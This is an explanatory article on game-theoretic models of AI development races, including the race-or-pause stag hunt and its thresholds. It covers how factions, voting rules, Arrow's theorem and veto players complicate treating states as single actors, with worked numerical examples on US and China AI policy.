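# Formal models of technology races in which states and firms are not single actors

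## The race model with two undivided players

A technology race is a competition in which several developers try to reach the same invention first, and second place is worth much less than first. A formal model of such a race specifies mathematically who the competitors are, what choices each has, and what each gets in every possible outcome. Since the early 2010s, researchers have built these models for artificial intelligence, mostly to find out whether rivals who all fear an accident will still cut their safety work to stay ahead. Nearly all of these models treat each competitor, whether a state or a company, as one decision-maker with one stable set of preferences. Political scientists call such a competitor a unitary actor, and this simplification can be called the single-actor assumption. Other models, most of them from political science and economics, drop the assumption and divide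 the state or company into the factions, agencies, legislatures, owners and developers who settle its policy among themselves.

Treating the United States as a single player can hide deep internal divisions. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described a new presidential task force on "super intelligence" that had to reconcile openly divided Cabinet camps. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight of new AI models, while the investor David Sacks and Emil Michael of the Pentagon were wary of anything that might slow development. Congress was divided too, and Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged consensus on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable that year. Agencies also disagree. In July 2026 the Air Force ordered military contractors to remove the AI company Anthropic's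 products from weapons software, but within a month the contractors learned that they could ignore the order for now. The National Security Agency, meanwhile, went on using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Lines of command can also shift. Officials at a federal AI centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

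Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, told Curi that it is "totally fine" for people in Washington to have different views, but that in the end "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else". This is more or less the best defence of the single-actor assumption. Disagreement inside a government does not affect the model if the government settles on one policy and the rival sees only that policy.

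"China" likewise covers a party leadership, ministries and companies with plans of their own. When the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a pause would give China an advantage, it pointed to the Alibaba chief executive's roadmap towards superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites this argument as typical of the case against pausing. The argument treats one company's investment plan as a move by the Chinese state. An AI company, too, has founders, investors, a board and research staff, who may disagree about what a six-month delay would be worth.

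### Games and equilibria

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as having two or more players, where each player has a set of strategies and a payoff function. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies according to how good the result is for that player. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium (hereafter "equilibrium") if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

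Two small games recur throughout the literature on AI races. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer together, worth 2 to each. Either can instead catch a hare alone, worth 1, but a hunter who tries for the deer alone gets nothing. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where both hunt the deer and one where both hunt hares, and each hunter's best choice depends on what she expects the other to do. The stag hunt is the more hopeful game because the players need only reassurance about each other to reach the better result, whereas in the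 prisoner's dilemma a player who is sure the other will cooperate still gains by defecting.

An economic agent is by definition an entity with preferences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, so it need not be a person. A modeller can make a state a player by writing down a payoff function for it, without checking whether anybody inside the state holds those preferences. Modellers therefore tend to treat states as single actors without arguing for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma between two economies, while in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of doom is high enough. Both papers give each side a single payoff function. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explicitly assume that states are rational actors that put their own survival first.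 They also warn that superintelligence would give the few people controlling it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. That warning is hard to reconcile with their assumption, because the people in a state where a coup is a real danger do not share a single interest in survival.

### From racing teams to racing states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began this line of models. Its players are development teams, each of which has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that the win does not end in disaster. Hostility between the teams raises the danger, and so, in most cases, does a larger number of teams. More information about capabilities also raises it, which surprised the authors. For example, when two teams are as hostile as the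 model permits and the largest possible gap in capability equals the full range of safety levels, the probability of disaster is one half if neither team knows either team's capability, and two thirds if both teams know both.

Thirteen years later Roussel and colleagues, a group of philosophers and others centred on KU Leuven in Belgium, replaced the teams with states. They ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant domains, could serve a state's own interest. (Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit such AI until it is safe.) Their model can be worked by hand and is a good single-actor baseline for judging models with more actors.

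Two states each choose whether to race or pause. To race is to go on developing with standard precautions. To pause is to stop for long enough to make the technology as safe as possible. One of the two then wins, and the win is either safe or a catastrophe for both. Five quantities describe the situation:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: the front-runner's lead in computing power, research and wealth | 0 (equal rivals) |
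| W | Winner's advantage: how much worse a safe loss is than a safe win, from 0 to 1 | 1 (winner takes all) |
| σ | Technological uncertainty: how easily luck can overturn a lead | 0.2 |
| s | Safety level: the chance that the winner keeps control | 1 after a pause, 0.85 after a race |
| C | Cost of losing control, in units of the value of a safe win | varies |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. In the 2013 model a disaster was worth 0, no worse than watching a hated rival succeed. The main change is that C can exceed 1, and most of the results depend on this. A catastrophe also harms both players. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the same group's essay for general readers (Chair Ethics and AI, KU Leuven), explains that a missile mainly harms the adversary, whereas an AI out of control also threatens its developer.

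The contest function turns a lead into a probability of winning. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

which is one half for equal rivals. A state that races against a pausing rival gains a head start equivalent to an extra capability lead of 1 − s, here 0.15. Its chance of winning becomes

P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)), with B = (1 − s)/σ = 0.75,

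or 0.68, which leaves the pauser 0.32. The expected payoff then weighs the two ways the race can end:

(chance of winning) × [own s − (1 − own s) × C] + (chance of losing) × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s) × C].

Suppose C = 1.5. If its rival pauses, a state gets 0.50 by also pausing, which gives it an even chance of a safe win, and 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5), or 0.42, by racing. If its rival races, it gets 0.17 by pausing and 0.20 by racing. Each state therefore does best to match its rival, which makes the game a stag hunt. Wrongly trusting a rival to pause loses only 0.03, so a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 30 percent likely to pause.

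Two thresholds for C mark where the best choice changes. For equal rivals they are

cooperation threshold = ½ × W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) − 1 ≈ 0.76,

unilateral threshold = ½ × sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) − 1 ≈ 2.16.

A state that puts C below 0.76 always races. Between 0.76 and 2.16 it pauses only if its rival pauses, and above 2.16 it always pauses.

Each threshold reflects a trade-off between winning safely and avoiding catastrophe. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50 to 58 percent, but it also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 10 percent. Racing is then worthwhile only if the state considers a catastrophe less than about three quarters as bad as a win is good. If the rival races, pausing lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42 to 32 percent and lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 10 percent, because the reckless rival may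 still win. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the state considers a catastrophe more than twice as bad as a win is good.

Roussel and colleagues name the resulting "worlds". In Preemption both states always race, in Safe Harmony both always pause, and Trust is the stag hunt in between. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a capability gap. It arises, for example, when one state leads by 0.2 and C stays at 1.5. The front-runner's unilateral threshold then drops to 0.70, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard's cooperation threshold rises to 1.57, so it races to overtake its paused rival.

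The 15 percent risk from racing is the paper's own estimate, drawn from expert surveys with widely differing answers. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about how much of the danger a pause would remove, and the model assumes a pause removes all of it. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formula somebody always builds it, and σ only determines how much a lead counts. The thresholds are also sensitive to σ and W. Halving σ to 0.1 raises them to 1.59 and 8.86, while lowering W to 0.7 instead reduces them to 0.23 and 1.22. The model is better evidence for the structure of the problem than for where any real state stands in it, and the paper claims little more. It does not predict a pause, but argues that the usual dismissal of pausing as necessarily against a state's interest is a mistake.

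### Whose cost of losing control?

The model assigns C to states and gives both states the same value. To argue that C is rising, Roussel and colleagues cite people inside states: researchers who signed open letters, the 64 percent of Americans who told pollsters that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe, and officials who set up safety institutes. They grant that concern among researchers and the public does not automatically become policy. In September 2026, Basu described the American president as "all gas, no brakes" and uninterested in dystopian risks or public disdain for AI. If the public and the president have different values of C, someone still has to combine them into a single value for the United States.

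In the running example, two equal rivals have the values above, and each contains three factions, which are groups with their own preferences and some influence on the decision. The factions agree about the technology and the value of winning. They disagree only about how bad an uncontrolled AI would be, and put C at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.

| Faction's C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Policy the faction wants |
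|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Pause if the rival pauses, otherwise race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.03 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

Each row is a different game. The faction with C = 0.5 is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever it expects the rival to do. The faction with C = 1.5 will pause if it is sure enough that the rival will too. The faction with C = 3 would pause even if the rival raced, though it would gain very little by doing so. A treaty with reliable inspections would therefore change only the choice of the faction with C = 1.5. All three factions prefer a world where both sides pause to one where both race, so a diplomat who asked only about that comparison would find no disagreement.

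This three-way split depends on the chosen values. With W at 0.7, even the faction with C = 0.5 would pause if the rival did, and the other two would pause whatever the rival did. With σ at 0.1, the two less worried factions would race whatever the rival did, and the most worried one would pause only if the rival did. Any doubt about the baseline's parameters therefore also applies to a model with factions. Each faction also measures C against its own value of a safe win, and standard game theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, does not compare one player's payoffs with another's. A C of 3 is six times a C of 0.5 only if a safe win is worth the same to both factions. The example assumes this, but it need not hold in real politics.

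Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out politics within each state. Among seven simplifications that future work might relax, they list "nested games", the contests that go on inside each nation while the nations compete. Their example is the American electoral calendar, where a ruling party that wants to keep the presidency may take short-term decisions at odds with the country's long-term interest. They warn that relaxing any of the seven can make a model more opaque and less widely applicable. In the running example, the baseline needs one value of C, and a reader can check its thresholds on a pocket calculator. With three factions on each side, the model needs six values, plus a rule for each state that combines its factions' preferences into one policy, which opinion polls cannot supply.

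## Deciding whether a divided player can be treated as one

Every state and company contains people who disagree, so disagreement alone is no reason to give up the single-actor assumption. The assumption fails when disagreement makes the player do things that no single payoff function could explain. In the running example, a state must decide what to do if its rival pauses and what to do if its rival races. If one value of C predicts both decisions, the modeller can use that value in the unchanged baseline and ignore the factions.

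Game theory does not specify who the players are. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) leaves that choice to the modeller and lists early models that split a state into several players. In 1968 Eisner analysed Vietnam War policy with North Vietnam, President Johnson and the American public as three players. Brito and Intriligator later suggested a game with six: the governments, electorates and military-industrial complexes of the United States and the Soviet Union. The two complexes cannot collude directly, but they know how to coordinate to advance their common goals, which a model with two undivided superpowers could not represent.

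The usual defence of treating a state as a single actor is practical. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay granted that the assumption was unrealistic, but he used it because it yielded the most predictions. He thought the alternative was a "largely unpredictable witches' cauldron" that theory could not handle. Liberty Fund's *How Should the State be Modeled?* quotes this defence and rejects it, arguing that people compete to control a state under rules, such as elections, and that a modeller who knows the rules can predict a good deal about their behaviour. That answers the objection that a divided state is too unpredictable to model, but it does not show that modelling the divisions changes any prediction about the race. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, accept that treating many people as one unit is sometimes appropriate, because it lets scholars concentrate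 on relations between nations.

A single rational actor must at least have transitive preferences, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A group can fail this requirement even when every member meets it.

### Majorities that contradict one another

Suppose a government must choose between racing, signing a treaty under which both sides stop and admit inspectors, and pausing on its own. Three factions with one vote each rank the policies as follows.

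| Faction | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Race | Treaty | Pause |
| Diplomatic | Treaty | Pause | Race |
| Sovereignty | Pause | Race | Treaty |

The sovereignty faction prefers a pause on the country's own terms to a race, and a race to a treaty, because it most wants to keep foreign inspectors out of the country's data centres. Each faction's ranking is coherent, but race beats treaty, treaty beats pause, and pause beats race, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. The government has no best policy, because a majority prefers something else to each of the three.

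Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result. The table below gives the outcome for each order, first when the factions vote for the option they prefer at each step, then when they look ahead to the final vote.

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result of voting step by step | Result of looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race or treaty | Pause | Pause | Treaty |
| Treaty or pause | Race | Race | Pause |
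| Race or pause | Treaty | Treaty | Race |

In the top row, for example, a military faction that looks ahead votes for the treaty, although it would rather race, because it knows that race would lose the final vote to pause, the option it likes least. Foresight changes the result in every row, but the person who sets the agenda still has power. A rival might see the policy change from one year to the next and conclude that the government had changed its mind, when only the order of the votes had changed.

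Cycles arise only when factions disagree in a particular pattern. Three factions can strictly rank three policies in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. The probability of a cycle would be 1 in 18 if all 216 combinations were equally likely, but they are not equally likely in a real government.

The factions in the running example cannot produce a cycle. With W = 1, a faction's payoff from any policy is the chance of a safe win minus C times the chance of catastrophe. Between any two policies, the factions with C above some threshold therefore favour the less risky one, and the rest favour the other. The faction with C = 1.5 has the middle value, so it is always in the majority. It votes with the most worried faction to pause if the rival pauses, and with the least worried faction to race if the rival races. So the state behaves exactly like one player with C = 1.5, even though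 a different majority makes each decision. A cycle would require the factions to disagree about something besides how bad losing control would be, such as foreign inspectors.

### What Arrow and McKelvey proved

Perhaps some other procedure would avoid cycles where majority voting does not. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that no procedure can do so in general without giving up something that most people would want to keep. His theorem, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, applies whenever there are more than two options. No procedure for turning members' rankings into a group ranking can then meet all five of these conditions:

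- It works for every combination of rankings the members might have.
- It always produces a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how members rank those two.

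Arrow proved that no acceptable procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking. He did not prove that governments are irrational, or that a given set of factions will cycle. Three people ranking three options, with ties allowed, can produce 2,197 sets of rankings, and someone modelling a particular government usually knows enough to rule most of them out. The theorem matters more for a model meant to cover many governments, or one government over decades.

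A state in which the president decides everything violates Arrow's non-dictatorship condition but can satisfy the other four, so it can be treated as a single actor. Scott Kupor described the American government in roughly this way. But a dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-person committee whose most conformist member always copies the person sitting closest to him. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he counts as a dictator even though he only follows someone else. Finding that policy always matches one agency's wishes is therefore not enough to show that the agency makes the policy.

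Arrow's theorem does not show how far a group's choices can move once its majority preferences cycle. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that, when policies vary along several dimensions, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and a suitable series of votes can lead from any policy to any other. Suppose three agencies share 100 units of computing power, split 34, 33 and 33. Three majority votes can give nearly all of it to the largest agency, even if every agency votes for the split that gives it more. The head of the largest agency first proposes 50, 50 and 0, and the first two agencies vote for it. The next proposal is 75, 0 and 25, which the first and third agencies support. The final proposal is 98, 1 and 1. The first agency gains again, and the second votes for it because one unit is more than nothing.

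UC San Diego's lecture *Domestic Politics and Social Choice* warns that an analyst may find a group's choices completely unpredictable. The warning is fair for bare majority voting, but McKelvey's result requires that someone can go on making proposals, that nobody has a veto, and that members judge each proposal without thinking about the next. Two of the agencies would vote to return to the original split, so the outcome depends on who can stop the voting. Governments have budget deadlines, committee chairs and rules about who may propose what, which keep most governments' choices from shifting very far. The theorem is therefore a good reason to include such rules in a model with several factions, but a poor reason to expect chaos.

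### Conditions that restore a single player

A modeller can escape the cycle by allowing only two options. The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura worked out how many options a voting rule can handle. A rule's Nakamura number is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member common to all of them, and a best option always exists if there are fewer options than that number. With three factions and majority rule, any two winning coalitions share a member, but no faction belongs to all three pairs. The Nakamura number is therefore three, and the rule can handle two options. The running example has only two, race and pause, so it is safe on this ground as well. If the modeller adds a treaty with inspectors as a third policy and lets the factions rank the three policies in any way they like, a best option is no longer guaranteed.

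Stricter rules can handle more options. If four of five factions must agree, the Nakamura number is five, so a choice among four options cannot cycle. If one faction belongs to every winning coalition, as a president with an unbreakable veto does, the number is infinite. But under stricter rules, many policies may count as "best" simply because no coalition can replace them. Such a state does not cycle between policies, but it may be unable to change the policy already in force, which therefore matters a great deal.

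A divided state can also be treated as one player when its members' preferences fall along one line. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black considered voters who can all place the options in the same order, for instance from most dovish to most hawkish. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. With an odd number of such voters, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters to one side as to the other. The state can then be modelled as that voter. With an even number the result can fail, but a fixed tie-breaking vote restores it.

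The sovereignty faction violates the condition because, when the policies are ordered from race through treaty to pause, it prefers both ends to the middle. Reordering the three policies doesn't help, since the condition requires that no faction rank the middle policy last, and each policy is some faction's last choice. Whether real officials see AI policy along one line is an empirical question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern, which suggests that a long-running interagency process may be easier to model as one player than a hurried one.

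Black's method counts how many factions are on each side and ignores how strongly they feel. A weighted sum takes strength into account. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every member of a group chooses consistently under risk, the group does too, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's payoff must be a weighted sum of the members' payoffs. He was writing about ethics, but a modeller can read the weights as influence. In the running example the sum is very simple. All factions agree on the chances of a safe win and of a catastrophe, so the state's payoff is

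(chance of a safe win) − (weighted mean of C) × (chance of catastrophe).

The state is then a single player whose C is the weighted mean of its factions' values. Suppose the factions with C of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The weighted mean is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.4. This lies between the baseline's thresholds of 0.76 and 2.16, so the state pauses if its rival does and races otherwise.

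Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The example can add the factions' utilities because it assumes that all factions value a safe win equally, but the factions must also agree on the probabilities. If one faction thinks racing carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and another thinks 40 percent, no single mean of C captures the disagreement. Harsanyi's theorem also does not show how to find the weights, so the modeller has to get them from evidence about who wins arguments inside the government.

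The choice between the median and the mean can change the answer even when no cycle is possible. If the most worried faction put C at 10 instead of 3, the median would still be 1.5 and a majority vote would still make the state a conditional pauser. But the weighted mean would rise to 2.8, and the state would pause whatever its rival did. A modeller therefore has to know whether a small faction that cares intensely can get its way by bargaining or the majority outvotes it.

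### Bureaucracies and groups as agents

In 1988 the political scientist Christopher Achen argued that a state with bureaucratic politics can be represented as a unitary rational actor. According to O'Neill, Achen gave conditions on a state's decision-making process under which it would act as if it had a utility function, even though competing domestic groups determined its behaviour. This is the strongest reply to the claim that listing the factions is enough to refute a single-actor model, but it holds only under those conditions. O'Neill's summary does not list them, though they must at least exclude cyclic preferences, because an actor with a utility function cannot prefer race to treaty, treaty to pause and pause to race. Anyone who invokes Achen for an AI race has to show that the government in question satisfies his conditions.

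In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be a genuine agent if it forms views and goals and acts on them consistently. Majorities on connected questions can contradict each other, so List and Pettit do not think the members' opinions on each question settle what the group's opinion should be.

Suppose three factions agree that the government should pause only if racing is seriously dangerous and a pause would remove the danger. The first accepts both claims and wants to pause. The second accepts that racing is dangerous but doubts that a pause would remove the danger. The third believes a pause would remove such a danger but doubts that it is real. Two of the three factions accept each claim, but two of the three reject the pause.

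This example counts against treating a group as one mind, since a government that voted on all three questions would contradict itself. But List and Pettit also see a remedy in it. The government can vote on the reasons and accept whatever policy follows from them. It would then be a consistent, single actor, but it would pause even though most of its factions oppose pausing, so nobody could predict its policy by asking the factions what they wanted. A government that voted only on the policy would race. The modeller therefore needs to know how the organisation reaches its decisions, which can't be learned from its members' opinions alone.

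### When a rival's move changes who has influence

All of these workarounds assume that each faction's influence stays the same. In a race it may change, because a rival's racing can strengthen the faction that already wanted to race. Suppose that, after the rival starts to race, the weights of the factions with C of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 shift from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The weighted mean of C falls to 0.425 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.725, just below the cooperation threshold of 0.76.

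| Influence on the decision | Mean C | If the rival races | If the rival pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1.4 | Race (0.22, against 0.18 for pausing) | Pause (0.50, against 0.43 for racing) |
| After the shift | 0.725 | Race (0.32, against 0.25 for pausing) | Race (0.503, against 0.500 for pausing) |

When the rival races, the divided state races in reply, as any conditional pauser would. When the rival then stops, a single actor with C fixed at 1.4 would stop too, because pausing is now worth 0.50 to it and racing 0.43. The divided state keeps racing because the people who would have stopped it no longer have enough influence. If the rival is also a conditional pauser, it will soon start racing again, and racing that would have been brief will last. Within this model, no single actor with fixed preferences would behave this way.

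The single-player assumption fails because the shift in influence lasts. If influence returned to its old pattern as soon as the rival paused, the state would do whatever its rival did, racing or pausing, and an observer could not tell it from a single player with C = 1.4. The assumption also survives small shifts. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a mean of 1.05, which still lies between the thresholds. A modeller therefore has to find out whether a rival's move can push the state across a threshold and whether the effect outlasts the move.

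The result in the example is sensitive to the numbers chosen. After the shift, the state gains only 0.003 by racing against a rival that has paused. With W at 0.7, the state would pause again once its rival did, and with σ at 0.1, it would have raced from the start. If the two more worried factions keep their relative strength, the least worried faction needs about 83 percent of the influence before the mean falls below the threshold. But if the weights are votes and a majority decides, the least worried faction needs only more than half, and the state then has that faction's payoffs of 0.53 for racing and 0.50 for pausing. The effect is therefore much easier to produce when one faction can win outright than when every faction keeps some influence.

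A state that goes on racing after its rival has paused is not necessarily divided, either. It may doubt that the pause is real, or it may be punishing the rival to discourage another sprint, which can make sense when the same two players meet repeatedly. Bendor and Hammond criticise the political scientist Graham Allison's well-known study of the Cuban missile crisis on similar grounds. Allison compared models of a divided government with a single-actor model that left out uncertainty, time and the rival's reactions, so the single-actor model was bound to look inadequate. Erratic behaviour is also weak evidence of internal conflict because, as Bendor and Hammond point out, a perfectly rational player sometimes has to be unpredictable. If the Soviet Union sent missiles only when inspection was lax, and the United States inspected closely only when it expected missiles, the only equilibrium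 was for both to act unpredictably.

These explanations differ in what would change the state's behaviour. Reliable inspections should persuade a doubtful single actor to pause, but they would not persuade a state whose mean C has fallen to 0.725, because that state would rather race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. A shift in influence should also leave traces inside the government, such as new appointments, larger budgets for one agency or the loss of an office that used to be consulted. The modeller should try a better single-actor model first if there are no such traces. If there are, the modeller could still keep one player and let its C change over time, but would need a rule for that change, most obviously one based on the factions.

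### Questions that point to a method

If one fixed payoff function cannot represent the player, the choice of method depends on where the divisions affect the decision. Those divisions may involve conflicting goals, but Bendor and Hammond note that officials who want the same thing can also fail to coordinate, especially when each sees a different part of the situation. Five questions help narrow the choice of method.

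| Question | Why the answer matters | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a change? | Vetoes prevent cycles but can freeze the existing policy | Models of veto players and the status quo |
| Who proposes? | With the same factions, a different order of votes can give a different policy | Models of how a legislative majority forms |
| Who ratifies? | A leader may sign an agreement that a legislature then rejects | Negotiation models with domestic ratifiers |
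| Who pays? | Investors, customers and governments may want different things from one developer | Models with several principals and one agent |
| Who follows routines? | An office may repeat its standard procedure without comparing payoffs at all | Organisational models and agent-based simulation |

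## Mapping who can block a change of policy

A government in which several people or bodies must all agree to a new policy often keeps the old one, even if most of them dislike it. George Tsebelis built a theory on this observation in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He calls anyone who must agree to a change of policy a veto player, and the status quo is the policy that continues if they don't all agree. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he contrasts Greece, where parliament alone can change a law, with the United States, where the House, the Senate and the president must all agree. Congress can override the president only with two thirds of each chamber.

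A modeller can apply the theory in four steps:

1. List every actor whose consent a change requires.
2. Place each actor's favourite policy, and the status quo, on a scale.
3. Find the winset, which contains every policy that all these actors prefer to the status quo.
4. Find out who makes the proposal that the others can only accept or reject. This actor is the agenda setter.

### Who belongs on the list

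Institutional veto players, such as a president or a legislative chamber, get their veto from the constitution. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition. Tsebelis starts with the institutions and, if the same coalition always controls a chamber, replaces that chamber with the coalition's parties. He leaves courts, powerful ministers and army officers off his general list because only some countries give them a veto, so the modeller has to judge each case.

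An official can run a department and hold strong views on a policy without being a veto player. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over restrictions on AI chips. He said officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that is accurate, neither secretary has a veto, and a model that gave them one would overstate how hard American chip policy is to change.

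### Finding the winset

Suppose three parties govern together and can pass a law only if all three agree. They must decide how strict the safety requirements for AI developers should be, on a scale from 0 (no requirements) to 100 (so strict that development stops). The parties' favourite points are 20, 50 and 80, and each party prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its favourite.

If the status quo is 10, the party at 20 will accept any policy between 10 and 30. The other two would accept much larger increases, so the winset runs from 10 to 30. If the party at 80 sets the agenda, it will propose just under 30, the most that the party at 20 will tolerate. If the status quo is 40, the party at 20 will accept only a looser policy and the party at 80 only a stricter one, so nothing can pass.

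| Status quo | Policies that can pass | Result if the party at 20 proposes | Result if the party at 80 proposes | Choice of a single actor at the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 40 | 20 | about 40 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 to 30 | 20 | about 30 | 50 |
| 40 | none | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 90 | 70 to 90 | about 70 | 80 | 50 |

Averaging the three parties' positions would wrongly predict 50 in every row. A majority vote would produce 50, the median, but when every party has a veto, the party at 50 has no effect on what can pass. Tsebelis says the other two absorb it. A party prefers a new policy to the old one if its favourite point lies on the new policy's side of the midpoint between the two policies. If 20 and 80 both lie on that side, so does everything in between. The distance between the most extreme veto players therefore matters more than the number of veto players. If the policy has several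 dimensions, the others absorb a player only if its favourite point lies within the area that theirs enclose. A party with moderate views on safety might therefore still matter a great deal if it refused to admit foreign inspectors.

The table also shows that a weaker status quo allows a larger reform. The party at 80 can get a policy of about 40 if there are no requirements, but only about 30 if some already exist. Once the policy is between 20 and 80, it cannot change again unless the parties change. Anyone who wants strict rules therefore has a reason to be wary of a modest first law.

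All this assumes that the parties cannot compensate one another. Suppose every party loses the same amount for each point of distance between the policy and its own position. Moving from 40 to 50 then leaves the party at 20 ten points worse off and the other two ten points better off each, so they could win its consent with regional subsidies or votes on another bill. If such side payments were unlimited, the parties would settle on 50 from any status quo, just as the single-actor model predicts. The party at 50 would then matter too, because without its gain, the remaining party's gain would only equal the loss of the party at 20. Tsebelis expects American laws to contain many side payments, since members of Congress often want something for their own constituencies before they agree. A modeller who expects generous side payments may do better using the average than the winset.

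### Vetoes preserve races and pauses alike

In the running example, suppose each of the three factions has a veto over its state's choice between racing and pausing. Whatever the rival does, the faction with C = 0.5 will block a move from racing to pausing, and the faction with C = 3 will block a move from pausing to racing. The state therefore keeps whichever policy it already has, and the faction with C = 1.5, which decided the policy under majority voting, no longer affects the outcome.

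Two rivals divided in this way can therefore both race or both pause indefinitely. One can also keep racing while the other keeps pausing, which could not last between two undivided players with C = 1.5. An undivided player that found every change of policy burdensome could show the same inertia, so the modeller still needs evidence that somebody is blocking the change.

None of the three factions would veto a pause if it were certain that the rival would stop too, because all three prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The faction with C = 0.5 would still gain by breaking the agreement later, but the faction with C = 3 could veto that. A state with vetoes can therefore make a credible promise to pause that an undivided state with C = 0.5 could not.

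Whether vetoes protect a pause depends on what happens when nobody acts. If a pause expires each year unless lawmakers renew it, a single opponent with a veto can end it by blocking renewal. If there is no law, companies can race without permission, so supporters of racing need only block new rules.

The status quo can also drift. If AI systems become more capable while the law stays the same, a requirement that once counted as 25 on the scale may later count as only 10. No alternative could replace it at 25, but at 10 the winset extends up to 30. Rapid technical progress can therefore make a reform possible even if no party has changed its mind.

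### Approvals for a US–China agreement

An AI agreement with China could take several legal forms in the United States. For a treaty, the president negotiates the text, two thirds of the Senate must consent, and the president then ratifies it. A congressional-executive agreement rests on a law that Congress passes before or after the negotiations. According to Emory Libraries, presidents use other executive agreements more often than treaties because these agreements do not need the Senate's consent. Many treaties and executive agreements need a further law before American bodies can enforce them (Congressional Research Service, 2015). A pause with inspections would probably require such a law, since officials would need legal powers to enter private data centres and penalise companies.

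Passing such a law usually takes more than a simple majority. Senators can try to block a bill by prolonging debate, which is called a filibuster, and ending one takes 60 of the 100 senators. In *Pivotal Politics*, the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that the decisive vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a presidential veto. The legislators who cast these votes are called pivots.

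Suppose, for example, that the senators' favourite points are spread evenly from 1 to 100 on the safety scale, that the House is spread the same way, and that the status quo is 10. Supporters of a stricter law can end a filibuster only with the votes of the 60 senators from 41 upwards. The senator at 41 is therefore the filibuster pivot, and will accept anything up to 72. A treaty or a veto override needs 67 votes, so its pivot is the senator at 34, who will accept anything up to 58. The table gives the results for two possible presidents, leaving aside what China would accept.

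| Route | Who proposes | President at 20: strictest possible policy | President at 20: result | President at 80: strictest possible policy | President at 80: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | Congress | 58 | 50 | 72 | 50 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President | 30 | 20 | 72 | 72 |
| Treaty | President | 30 | 20 | 58 | 58 |

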